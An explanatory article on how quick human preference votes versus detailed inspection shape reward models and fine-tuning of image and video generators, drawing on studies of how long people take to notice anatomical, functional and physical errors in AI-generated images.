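# Quick overall ratings versus detailed inspection as training signals for generative models

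## How do people's ratings become a training signal?

Developers first train text-to-image and text-to-video models on very large collections of captioned material, then tune them on human ratings so that the outputs come closer to what people want. Many of those ratings are choices between two outputs for the same prompt. For example, a rater might compare two pictures for the prompt "a woman playing guitar on a porch". The first has crisp detail and golden evening light, but two of the guitar strings hang slack and the fretting hand has six fingers. The second is flat and a little dull, but the hand is normal and the guitar is playable. The rater glances at both and clicks on the first. This click is a preference vote, and the database stores it as the prompt, the two pictures and the winner, without recording the slack strings or the extra finger.

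Automatic scores built from such votes can make the same choice. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) shows a clean image and a defective one for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". A widely used preference score rated the defective image higher, 0.290 to 0.227.

A quick choice of this kind is a gestalt rating, a single judgment of the whole output. An inspection-level rating requires the rater to examine parts of the output, by marking each defect or by answering a specific question such as whether every string runs from bridge to headstock. Many ratings fall between these two, depending on how long the rater looks, what the rater is asked and how much detail the answer records. Some faults take time to find, and *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) lists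 viewing time among the factors that affect how realistic an AI image appears.

How closely raters look and how much they record can vary separately. A rater may study a pair of images for a minute, notice a hand with six fingers, and still record only which image they prefer. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a procedure in which raters click on the elements that an output fails to satisfy, which requires closer inspection than a vote and records more detail. For ordinary votes, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for two sample pairs. Raters took 9.56 seconds on average for one and 5.74 for the other, with individual answers ranging from just under one second to almost 23. These timings suggest that a vote usually takes seconds, although two pairs are thin evidence about a dataset with more than a million comparisons.

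### Three things "good" can mean

Visual appeal is how attractive an output looks in its light, colour, sharpness, composition and style. Prompt faithfulness is how much of what the prompt asked for appears in the output. Structural correctness is whether the things shown are built and behave as such things normally do, regardless of the prompt. Both guitar pictures are faithful, since each has the woman, the guitar and the porch. The glossy one is more appealing, but the plain one is structurally correct.

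A structural error is a failure of structural correctness in anatomy, geometry, physics or how an object works. Errors in how an object works are called functional implausibilities, and they include the slack strings and a shoulder strap that merges into a jacket.

Faithfulness to the prompt and structural quality can also conflict. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) gave their annotators a worked example for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". One image showed elf ears instead of horns. The other had "severe structural issues", repeated parts and blur. The instructions ranked the elf-eared cat first, even though it was less faithful to the prompt.

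Published work often conflates the three senses. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes awkward limbs and facial expressions in generated people as a mismatch with human *aesthetic* preference. That is reasonable if malformed limbs are ugly enough for people to reject them, but less helpful for a fault that doesn't spoil the look of the picture, like a guitar string that goes nowhere. A vote merges all three senses into one answer, and nobody can tell afterwards how much weight the rater gave to each.

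### From a vote to a score

The usual procedure, as *SoliReward* (2025) summarises it, is to fit a reward model to human preferences and then adjust the generator to raise the reward model's score. To collect these preferences, one or more generators produce two or more images from a prompt, and a rater picks one. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) stores the result as a pair of numbers: [1, 0] if the first image won, [0, 1] if the second did, and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie.

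The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number. Kirstain and colleagues built PickScore from CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors and places matching ones close together. PickScore multiplies the prompt's vector by the image's vector (an inner product) and scales the result. HPSv3 instead uses a vision-language model with a small extra network on top to produce the score. The choice of network also limits which details can affect the score. HPS v2, another CLIP-based model, processes each image at 224 by 224 pixels, so a hand that spans a twentieth of the picture's width covers about eleven pixels, however clearly the raters saw it.

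To fit the network to votes, developers need a rule that connects two scores to a choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If image A has score rA and image B has score rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two pictures have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of winning the rater's vote. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring picture's chance to about 73%, a lead of 2 to about 88% and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the votes people actually cast more probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the winner beats the loser. Suppose the network scores the glossy guitar picture 1 point higher than the plain one. If the next rater also picks the glossy picture, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater picks the plain one, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the gap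 in the other direction, nearly three times as strongly. Ma and colleagues examined the loss functions behind PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward (another early reward model) and found that all of them reduce to this one for a pair with a clear winner.

Two properties of the formula matter for structural errors. First, it uses only the differences between scores, so no particular score means that an image is sound. If both guitarists have six fingers, the score of the picture people choose still goes up. Second, when many people vote on the same pair, the best-fitting gap between the scores depends only on how the votes split. If 73 out of 100 people choose the glossy picture, the gap is about 1, whether the other 27 rejected it because of the strings or because they prefer overcast weather.

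Votes are also hard to predict, even for people. Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and colleagues to guess which image a user of their app had preferred. The guessers scored 68.0% on a measure that gives half credit for some ties, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore. The task was hard partly because the guessers did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. To deal with disagreement, Ma and colleagues use a network that outputs a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single number, which makes its predictions less confident on doubtful pairs. They also collected 9 to 19 judgments per pair and trained on the pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. This filtering removes noise, but it probably also removes some pairs in which a minority of careful raters spotted a fault that the majority missed.

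### From a score to a new generator

Developers can use a reward model to filter training data, train the generator, select finished outputs and evaluate models (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Bias at the End of the Score*). Selection is the simplest, since a developer can generate, for example, 64 images and keep the one with the highest score without changing the generator. Training does change the generator, and there are two main ways to do it.

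Reinforcement learning uses the votes indirectly, through the reward model. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action and the finished picture's score as the reward. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a review of the field by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), gives the aim as maximising the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. In a popular version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the generator produces a group of pictures for one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training then makes the steps behind the high-scoring pictures more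 likely. The reward usually arrives only at the end and applies to the whole sequence, so if the glossy guitar picture is one of them, the steps that drew its sixth finger become more likely too. No person has voted on any of these new pictures, so the reward model has to extrapolate from votes on older ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score r with β · log(π(x) / πref(x)), where π(x) is the probability that the generator in training produces picture x, πref(x) is the same probability for a frozen copy made before training, and β is a constant that sets how strongly a change in probability counts. A picture's implied score therefore measures how much more likely training has made it. At the start the two copies are identical, so every implied score is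 0 and the formula gives each picture in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. When the gap reaches 1, the formula gives the winner a 73% chance. Diffusion models do not directly give the probability of a finished picture, so the version of DPO for images estimates it from how accurately the model removes noise from that picture. A reward model can also choose the winners and losers in place of raters.

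A reward model can also train the generator more directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, noticed that in a run of 40 denoising steps, their reward model's scores usually separated good pictures from bad ones after about 30. Their method, reward feedback learning, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished picture, scores it and passes the gradient of the score back into the generator. The gradient gives an exact direction in which to change each of the generator's weights, whereas GRPO has to generate several pictures and compare them.

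All this is now routine. Wu, Yang and colleagues reviewed ten technical reports on leading image generators from April 2025 to April 2026, and all ten described a reinforcement learning stage, typically a combination of DPO and GRPO (the review counts DPO as part of that stage). The training labels are more varied than a plain vote. The Z-Image team, for example, trains its reward model on instruction following, whether an image looks AI-made, and aesthetic quality. It restricts DPO to dimensions it considers objective and verifiable, because producing consistent preference pairs for taste and style requires slow expert work.

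In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators score each of six candidate images from 1 to 5 for quality. The developers discard the 3s, pair the 4s and 5s with the 1s and 2s, and run DPO on these pairs to reduce structural deficiencies. They report a significant drop in bad cases. Each score is a single judgment of the whole image, so this is some evidence that overall ratings can carry information about structure, at least when the team is trying to fix structure.

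### What the early datasets asked raters

Four public datasets from 2023 supplied much of the data for this work and are still used. *FestDPO* (2026) uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs, and the training set for HPSv3 includes pairs from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPS v2. The raters' tasks differed considerably between datasets.

Wu, Sun and colleagues built the first HPS dataset without asking users which pictures they preferred. They downloaded the chat history of a Discord channel in which a bot drew several pictures for each prompt and the user could send one back for refinement. They counted the picture sent back as the preferred one, which gave 25,205 choices, most of them from sets of four. A user may well pick the picture with the best composition and hope that the next round fixes a badly drawn hand, so the choice is poor evidence that the user missed the fault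 or didn't mind it.

Pick-a-Pic was collected through a web app built for the purpose. Users wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user compared again. Users were given no criteria for choosing and were not prompted to check details such as fingers. Kirstain and colleagues tried other layouts but kept two images with ties because it did best on user engagement and agreement between raters. They banned users who judged "at an unreasonably fast pace". The main strength of the data is that the people voting had written the prompts themselves and knew what they wanted.

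For HPS v2, Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 57 contractors and gave them written rules. Annotators had to prefer an image with more aesthetic appeal and fidelity over one that matched the prompt better, and to reject an image with severe distortion and blur in favour of its rival. They were to judge by prompt match only when two images were about equally attractive. These rules penalise gross structural failure, as with the horned cat, but they offer little help with the guitar pair, where the distortion is local and the defective picture is the sharper one.

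Two years later, Ma and colleagues instruct raters for HPSv3 to weigh fine detail, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions together, then choose the image they prefer. They warn raters against judging by the match with the text alone. They also list overall coherence as a criterion, meaning the logical consistency and naturalness of the scene. Structure is therefore one of several criteria in a decision that may take six seconds.

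ImageReward went furthest in asking annotators to inspect details. Xu and colleagues told them that a picture should be true to the shape and characteristics of the object, and gave examples: Spider-Man has two legs, a unicorn has one horn, and people eat noodles with utensils, not their hands. Before ranking the images, annotators scored each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match with the text and fidelity. They also ticked boxes for specific problems, including abnormal body parts, repeated generation (such as a horse's hindquarters with another body attached) and blur. Averaged over all prompts, annotators flagged body problems in about 21% of images and repeated generation, the next most common problem, in 3%.

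This is close to inspection, so a gestalt label can come from raters whose instructions mentioned structure. But the fidelity scale mixed structure with looks. A 7 required a picture free of errors and also "beautiful and coordinated". A 1 was for an obvious error that seriously damaged the picture's beauty or coordination. The example for a 4 was a car with its tyres visibly detached from the body, an obvious mistake in a picture that held together overall. On that scale, an error lowers the rating more when it does more damage to the picture's overall look, so the slack guitar strings might lower it very little.

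Annotators then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt from best to worst. The guidelines usually placed fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the prompt. They made an exception for an image that matched the prompt clearly better and had only slightly lower fidelity, provided that the body was drawn correctly. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's earlier scores, so what annotators found during inspection influenced the ranking.

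Xu and colleagues split each ranking into pairs, up to 36 for nine images, and trained the reward model on those pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. They did not use the tick boxes or the separate fidelity scores in this training, so an image ranked last because its horse had five legs enters the loss in the same form as one ranked last because of muddy colours.

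## What do people miss when they look at an image briefly?

A vote can penalise a slack guitar string only if the rater notices it, and raters often decide within seconds. A glance does give people the general content of a picture. In *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers a stream of images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. Individual workers missed some targets and pressed late. But after the researchers corrected for the delay and combined five workers' responses, 97% of the positive labels were right, the same precision that three workers reached at 1.7 seconds per image. The method also worked for scenes such as people eating breakfast, where workers have to see how several objects relate.

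A glance should be enough to see that a picture shows a woman playing guitar on a porch. It is harder to establish whether people would also notice that the guitar is unplayable. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control or record how long people look at an image when judging whether it is a photograph or AI-generated.

### What changes between one second and twenty

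*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* reports a 2024 experiment, run by a team based mainly at Northwestern University, in which visitors to a public website judged one image at a time as real or AI-generated. The main phase collected 539,749 responses from 37,568 people on 149 real photographs and 450 images made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The first five images each visitor saw had no time limit. After that, the site randomly gave each image a display time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. It announced the limit in advance, and the countdown started when the visitor clicked to reveal the image. Randomising the times keeps the effect of viewing time separate from the skill of careful people, who tend to look longer.

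The team deliberately chose difficult images, generating more than 3,000 and keeping those that did not look AI-generated at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they later generated 482 new images from 39 of the same prompts and used them all. The hand-picked images were harder to identify as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones.

The team also excluded responses from people who had seen the image before (2% of the total) and from people who failed an attention check. They removed every image that people identified correctly more than 90% of the time, which took out 68 AI images and 4 real ones. The results therefore don't cover images with glaring faults, such as a hand so malformed that nearly everyone spotted it.

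| Display time | Correct answers on AI images | AI images that people identified no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | about 82% | 17% |

People reach most of their accuracy within one second, and half of the ten-point gain from looking longer comes by five seconds. Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, then levelled off. This makes sense if people use the extra time to search for faults, since a longer search of a real photograph turns up nothing decisive.

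The last column probably covers images that people misclassify at rates consistent with guessing, which would include images with accuracies slightly above 50%. The team describes them this way in one place but elsewhere says they were identified "below random chance". If 43% of the images really had accuracies under 50%, the others would have to average roughly 89% or more to produce an overall figure of 72%, which is unlikely in a set without its easiest images.

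Averages also hide large changes on individual images. For one picture, 27% of answers were correct at one second and 70% at twenty. For another, the figure rose from 44% to 82%. Most people mistook both pictures for photographs at one second but not at twenty.

### Functional errors take longest to see

The Northwestern team sorted the faults into five types:

- **Anatomical implausibilities** include extra fingers, overlong necks and merged bodies.
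- **Stylistic artifacts** include waxy skin, cinematic lighting and parts that look pasted in.
- **Functional implausibilities** include, besides faults like the slack strings, objects that people hold in unlikely ways, garbled text and malformed buttons or buckles.
- **Violations of physics** include shadows that fall in different directions and reflections that don't match the scene.
- **Sociocultural implausibilities** are scenes that would be very unlikely in life, such as swimsuits at a funeral.

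Stylistic and sociocultural faults are different from structural errors. For example, a waxy face can still have correct anatomy. The distinction matters because people can identify an AI image from its style alone.

To compare the types of fault, the team annotated the 218 images with accuracy below 80%. Four co-authors marked the faults independently, two others reviewed each annotation, and a fifth checked the whole set for consistency. Only 20 images had physics violations and 12 had sociocultural ones, so the comparison covers the other three types.

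When people saw an image for one second, they were right 55% of the time if it had functional errors, 59% if it had anatomical errors and 60% if it had stylistic ones. With unlimited time, accuracy rose by 18 points for images with functional errors and by 11 points for each of the other types, which brought the three roughly level. Overall, 54% of answers were correct for a picture of a tennis player with a lopsided racket, loose strings and a glitchy pattern on the shirt, compared with 84% for an image of three students with malformed fingers.

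The Northwestern team suggests that people miss functional errors because these often appear away from the main subject and because spotting them takes some familiarity with the object. A guitarist might notice slack strings that other people would miss however long they looked.

The 18-point difference shows that people rejected images with functional errors more often when they had more time. This suggests that they found more of those errors, but does not measure it directly, because the site recorded only "real" or "AI-generated" and many of the images had several kinds of fault. A visitor could have answered correctly on the tennis picture because the skin looked odd.

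Visitors could also explain why they thought an image was AI-generated, and they left 34,675 comments. The team used GPT-3.5 to sort the comments by theme.

| Type of fault | Annotated images with the fault | Comments that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 58.7% | 21% |
| Anatomical | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic | 39.0% | 30% |
| Physics | 9.2% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | 5.5% | 4% |

Functional errors were the most common fault in the annotated images, yet people mentioned them about a third as often as they mentioned bodies and faces. Part of this gap may come from the method, since the annotations cover only the hardest images, while the comments come from across the site, including easy images where a mangled hand would attract attention. Someone who has already noticed a sixth finger also has no reason to go on and mention errors in the guitar strings. Physics violations made up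 a larger share of comments than of images, so people do notice some faults that don't involve bodies.

### When viewers set their own pace

Two more recent experiments let participants decide how long to look, and got very different results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people classified pictures of men and women, in sets of 20, as real or generated by Midjourney v7. They took 7.3 seconds per picture on average and got 54% right, barely better than guessing. Fast answers were close to random, and accuracy rose as people took longer.

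Pavão plotted the response times of correct and incorrect answers as two curves, which cross at around 15 seconds, and concluded that people need deliberate inspection to beat chance. The crossing point is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If each curve shows the distribution of response times within one group of answers, the curves cross where accuracy equals the overall average, 54% here. The participants also chose their own speed, so the slower ones may have been better at the task.

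Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found much better performance in less time. Their 1,664 participants were 85% accurate in judging a mix of real portraits and ones made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. On phones, people averaged 3.2 seconds and 80% accuracy on the ChatGPT-4o portraits, and 2.7 seconds and 88% accuracy on the Imagen 3 ones. Correct answers were about half a second faster for AI portraits than for real ones, while wrong answers were slightly slower. This would happen if some AI portraits were immediately recognizable as fake and others still looked real after longer inspection.

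This is good evidence that brief looks can work, but it mostly concerns style. Among phone users, those who said they relied on texture scored 4 points higher than those who didn't, after adjusting for age, sex and the other cues they reported. Those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. People can notice such qualities without examining any one part of the picture.

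The difference between 54% and 85% probably comes more from the images than from the viewers. Pavão ran each prompt several times and picked the most realistic results by hand. Kim and Kim had each generator write a prompt from a real portrait and then generate an image from it. Differences between image sets can easily outweigh the effect of a few seconds of viewing, so the randomised Northwestern experiment is much better evidence about viewing time than a comparison of these two studies.

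### Where viewers look when they are not searching for fakes

Participants in the experiments above were all looking for fakes, whereas preference raters choose the output they like better. Eye tracking gives some idea of how much this difference matters. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, recorded the eye movements of 40 people as they watched five-second clips. Half the clips were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated the other half from a frame and a description of each real clip. Participants first watched 20 clips as they would any online video and described each in a sentence. After a break, they watched 20 more and judged whether each was AI-generated.

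The tracker recorded fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot), their length, the distance between them and pupil size. On the AI clips, people who were looking for fakes made shorter fixations with longer jumps between them, so their gaze covered more of the frame. In one clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while a stick on a nearby apparatus turns into two. People who were just watching looked mainly at the balloon and then at its remains on the table. Those looking for fakes spread their attention more widely and looked more at the stick.

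We would expect this behaviour if ordinary viewers miss errors outside the main action. But the balloon clip is only one example, and the researchers did not test whether the ordinary viewers had noticed the second stick. Every participant also did the search task second, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the change. Even when searching, people judged only 66.4% of the clips correctly. In a clip where a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown as another ball rolls past, people who thought the video was real had looked more at other parts of the frame.

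People also look at different parts of a clip when they watch it a second time. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 90 participants watched each five-second clip twice before judging it. For the first 40 participants, the researchers compared gaze with the output of a saliency model, a network that predicts where people will look from the video's content alone. On AI clips, the correlation between actual and predicted gaze fell from 0.600 on the first viewing to 0.547 on the second. In one clip, juice pours from a dispenser while the level inside stays the same. Viewers first watched the stream, then looked at the level.

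Some of this shift is unrelated to errors, since the correlation fell slightly more on real clips (from 0.591 to 0.525), which have no generation errors to find. People who have already seen the main event may just look elsewhere the second time. Whatever the cause, someone who watches a video once before rating it will mostly follow the movement. These 40 participants judged 78.4% of clips correctly, compared with 70.8% for the physics clips in the single-viewing study, though the people and the selection of clips were different. They also knew from the start that some clips were AI-generated, so even on the first viewing they were partly looking for signs of it.

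A long look at a still image can mean that the viewer has found a fault or is searching for one that isn't there. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces*, Huang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2024) showed 20 people 360 faces each, half of them generated. The participants answered correctly 76.8% of the time. They looked longer at faces they called fake, but the generated faces they correctly called fake received the fewest fixations, and the real faces they wrongly called fake received the most.

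Preference raters would probably notice fewer structural errors than participants in the Northwestern experiment, who were looking for fakes, did in the same time, because raters haven't been told to search. The times reported for two sample pairs in HPSv3 work out to roughly three to five seconds per image, a range in which accuracy in the Northwestern experiment was still rising. Participants in that experiment could also identify fakes by spotting waxy skin, so their scores overstate how many structural errors they saw.

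Other differences favour the preference rater. Ordinary generator output contains more obvious faults than the hand-picked images in these experiments. A rater also sees two pictures of the same subject side by side. Seeing a normal hand next to a malformed one may make the fault easier to notice, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Quick looks can still rank generators correctly

The best evidence that brief viewing loses little comes from *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that measured how realistic people found images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. It used two tests, each with 30 people per generator.

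In the timed test, people see an image briefly, followed by visual noise to stop any further processing, and say whether the image was real. The display time starts at 500 milliseconds, then shortens after correct answers and lengthens after mistakes, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The generator's score is the display time at which people settle, averaged over three blocks of 150 images, and a higher score means more convincing images. In the other test, people judge 50 real and 50 generated images with no time limit, and the score is the percentage they get wrong.

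| Generator | Face images | Timed score | Errors without a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | 64 × 64 pixels | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN | 64 × 64 pixels | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| StyleGAN, truncated | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 363 ms | 27.6% |
| StyleGAN, not truncated | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 241 ms | 19.0% |
| BEGAN | 64 × 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP | 64 × 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 3.8% |

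The timed and untimed tests ranked the generators in the same order, with a rank correlation of 1.0. However, the timed test couldn't separate the two lowest-ranked generators, BEGAN and WGAN-GP, because both hit its 100-millisecond floor. Only the untimed test could tell them apart. If half a second gives the same ranking as unlimited time, a developer who wants to know which of two generators is better may not need slow inspection.

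But agreement about generators does not imply agreement about individual pictures. Each score averages over many images, so a fault that people miss in one picture hardly affects it. The rankings also agree whenever the generator with better skin texture draws better anatomy too, which was probably true of GANs that differed this much in overall quality. In a preference vote between outputs from similar generators, the sharper image can easily be the one with the broken guitar. Zhou and colleagues did not test that case. Four of the six rows involve faces only 64 pixels across, which leave very little to inspect.

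The untimed test also shows that people rarely accept severe structural failures. When Zhou and colleagues tested other kinds of images, people misjudged 12–20% of lemon images but only 4–7% of French horn images and 2–3% of baseball player images. GANs rendered instruments and bodies in action worst.

### Some errors survive unlimited time

Giving raters more time does not seem to be enough for them to catch errors in shadows and reflections, though both follow simple geometry. Light travels in straight lines, so a line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light source. In a scene with one light, these lines all meet at a single point. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror also meet at one point in the picture. Anyone with a ruler can check an image this way, provided it shows enough matching points.

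Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019), in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, tested whether people can spot inconsistent shadows by eye. They made city scenes in 3D software and, in half of them, replaced one lamppost's shadow with one cast by a light in a different position. Each participant first saw the lamppost highlighted for four seconds, then the whole scene with a dot marking the lamppost's base. Participants had unlimited time to decide whether its shadow fitted the others. These conditions were close to ideal for inspection, since participants had to answer only one question about one object.

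The 102 participants were right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows but spotted only 46% of the false ones, so they mainly erred by accepting false shadows. Neither longer response times nor greater confidence predicted better answers. In another version, participants scrolled through 11 positions of the shadow and chose the one they thought fitted. They picked the right one 25% of the time, against 9% for guessing, and came within one step of it 55% of the time.

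People were better at detecting false reflections when the error was larger. In the first reflection test, the false reflection was off by an average of 1 degree and people scored 50%, the same as guessing. When the researchers increased the error to 3.5 degrees and moved the meeting point of the lines closer to the centre of the image, the score rose to 73%. With the meeting point still close and an error of 2.4 degrees, people scored 62%. People may also pay less attention to mirrors in general. Psychonomic Society's *Who is the fairest in the land?* describes experiments in which viewers took significantly longer to find a changing object when the change appeared in a mirror.

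Large errors are much easier to spot. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* summarises work by Farid and Bravo on simple computer-generated scenes. People identified the false scenes almost perfectly when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the two lights were on the same side of the room. So inspectors can probably catch a generated street scene with shadows pointing both left and right, but their answers about a shadow that is a few degrees off would be close to noise. Functional errors look more promising for inspection, since accuracy on images that contained them improved the most with viewing time.

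A rater who senses that something is wrong may also be unable to point to it. Axios' *We aren't very good at spotting fake photos* (2017) reports that more than 1,300 people in an earlier study by Nightingale judged whether photographs had been edited, and that they were right about 60% of the time in the first experiment. Nightingale and colleagues add that people who correctly called a photograph manipulated often could not locate the change. This is a problem for any rating scheme that asks people to mark each defect.

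## What do preference votes reward?

A rater may notice slack guitar strings in a glossy picture and still vote for it, or miss them and reject the picture for some other reason. To find out how much structure affects votes, researchers have to compare the votes with other judgments of the same images.

### Raters spend a few seconds on each judgment

In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) report the average voting time for a far larger set of votes than the two pairs that Ma and colleagues timed for HPSv3. They work for Rapidata, a company that sells ratings collected from people around the world through mobile apps. Each session included up to three comparisons and took 12.5 seconds on average. That is about four seconds per comparison, or two per image, if every session had three comparisons, and more if some had fewer.

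Anyone who answered faster than a set minimum had to wait five seconds before continuing. The company also mixed in comparisons with an obvious right answer. These checks discourage random clicking, but someone who glances at both images and honestly picks the brighter one will pass them.

Experts take longer than ordinary voters to compare a pair. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to compare paintings in pairs. Each expert's median time was between 21 and 28 seconds per pair, and the software enforced a minimum of 10 seconds. But the experts gave five verdicts on each pair, covering brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. That leaves about four to six seconds per verdict, similar to an ordinary vote, although the experts were looking at the same two paintings throughout.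 The total of 108 hours gives a mean of roughly 40 seconds per pair, so some pairs took much longer than the median.

The same experts also scored each painting from 1 to 5. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared pairs (0.795 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they gave scores (0.697). They scored the paintings first, so familiarity with them may explain part of the difference. Still, votes seem to measure taste consistently.

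Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are judging structure. Ma and colleagues accepted only annotators who made the same choice as a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This probably raised agreement in their dataset, but it selected for artistic judgment, and skill at judging composition may not help an annotator notice a misplaced guitar string.

### The same images judged for preference and for coherence

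Rapidata's votes measure both how much people like an image and how plausible they find it, so the two can be compared directly. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen used Flux.1, DALL-E 3, Midjourney 5.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 to generate four images each for 282 prompts. They paired every image with the 12 images that the other models had made from the same prompt. For each pair, they collected 26 votes on each of three questions, more than two million votes in all.

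For preference, raters chose the image they preferred. For coherence, they chose the one that was "more plausible to exist" and had "fewer odd or impossible-looking things". Raters saw the prompt only for the third question, about which image matched it better, so faithfulness to the prompt could not directly influence the preference votes.

| Model | Preference | Coherence | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
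| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| Midjourney 5.2 | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

These Bradley–Terry scores take a different form from those used for reward models. They add up to 100 for each question, and a model's chance of beating another is its score divided by the sum of the two.

Flux.1 ranked first on both preference and coherence. The models below it ranked in exactly the opposite order on the two measures, as we might expect if people's preferences depend on something other than plausibility. But the differences between those models are small. DALL-E 3 would win 52.4% of preference votes against Stable Diffusion 3 and 48.8% of coherence votes, a difference of fewer than 4 votes in 100. Flux.1 has a larger lead. It would win 57.6% of preference votes against Stable Diffusion 3 and 56.4% of coherence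 votes against DALL-E 3.

A comparison of four models can show that the two questions sometimes produce different rankings, but not how often they do. The correlation between preference and coherence scores is 0.90, almost entirely because of Flux.1, while the rank correlation is only 0.2. A fifth model could change either figure a great deal.

An error in the study makes the reversal less certain. For 19 of the prompts, Stable Diffusion received corrupted text and produced bland or senseless images. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen estimate that this affected about 1.5% of all comparisons and consider it negligible. But 19 prompts are 6.7% of the total. If Stable Diffusion lost nine out of ten preference votes on those prompts, it would have won slightly more than half of its votes against DALL-E 3 on the others, and might no longer rank last. The bland images may even have helped it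 on coherence, since they contain little that could look odd.

The coherence question also penalises faithful pictures of impossible things. For the prompt "A pizza cooking an oven", most models ignored the strange wording, while DALL-E 3 captured the idea that the pizza was doing the cooking. A rater who hadn't seen the prompt could reasonably call that image less plausible. In a later version, Rapidata asks which image feels less weird "for its style when you look closely", which allows for unrealistic styles and encourages inspection. The 2024 coherence votes took the same few seconds as the preference votes, so they were still quick overall ratings, but on a more specific question.

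Rapidata has a commercial interest in showing that quick ratings work, and the paper promotes their speed and scale. That is a reason for caution about the paper's claims about the quality of the votes, though this interest doesn't obviously favour any of the four generators.

### Overall ratings also track anatomy

If people voted only on style, their overall choices would have little to do with anatomy. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, collected overall and detailed ratings of the same pairs. More than 40 AI researchers rated about 30 pairs each, with images from 14 open models. On a five-point scale, they marked which image was better and by how much, both overall and on each of six attributes:

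- **Aesthetics** was which image looked better.
- **Style** covered stylistic and colour details.
- **Composition** was whether things appeared in the right number and place.
- **Object adherence** was whether the objects in the prompt appeared.
- **Artifacts** meant sparkles or unrendered patches, and excluded deformed objects.
- **Anatomy** meant the shape of bodies and objects, without deformed or missing parts.

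Anatomy is the closest of these to structural correctness. Slack guitar strings would probably count as an anatomy error, although the name may have led some raters to think only of bodies.

Overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetics, but also with every other attribute except object adherence. This counts against the idea that people reward style alone. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may matter relatively little to people's preferences. Alternatively, both images in a pair may usually have contained the requested objects, leaving raters little difference to reward.

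AI researchers know where generators tend to fail, so they may check hands more often than most people do. But college students also rated some of the same pairs, and their ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute. The researchers' overall ratings also ranked the generators much as a larger public voting site did, with a correlation of 0.87. Only one person rated each pair, so the study doesn't measure how closely two raters would agree about the anatomy in a particular image.

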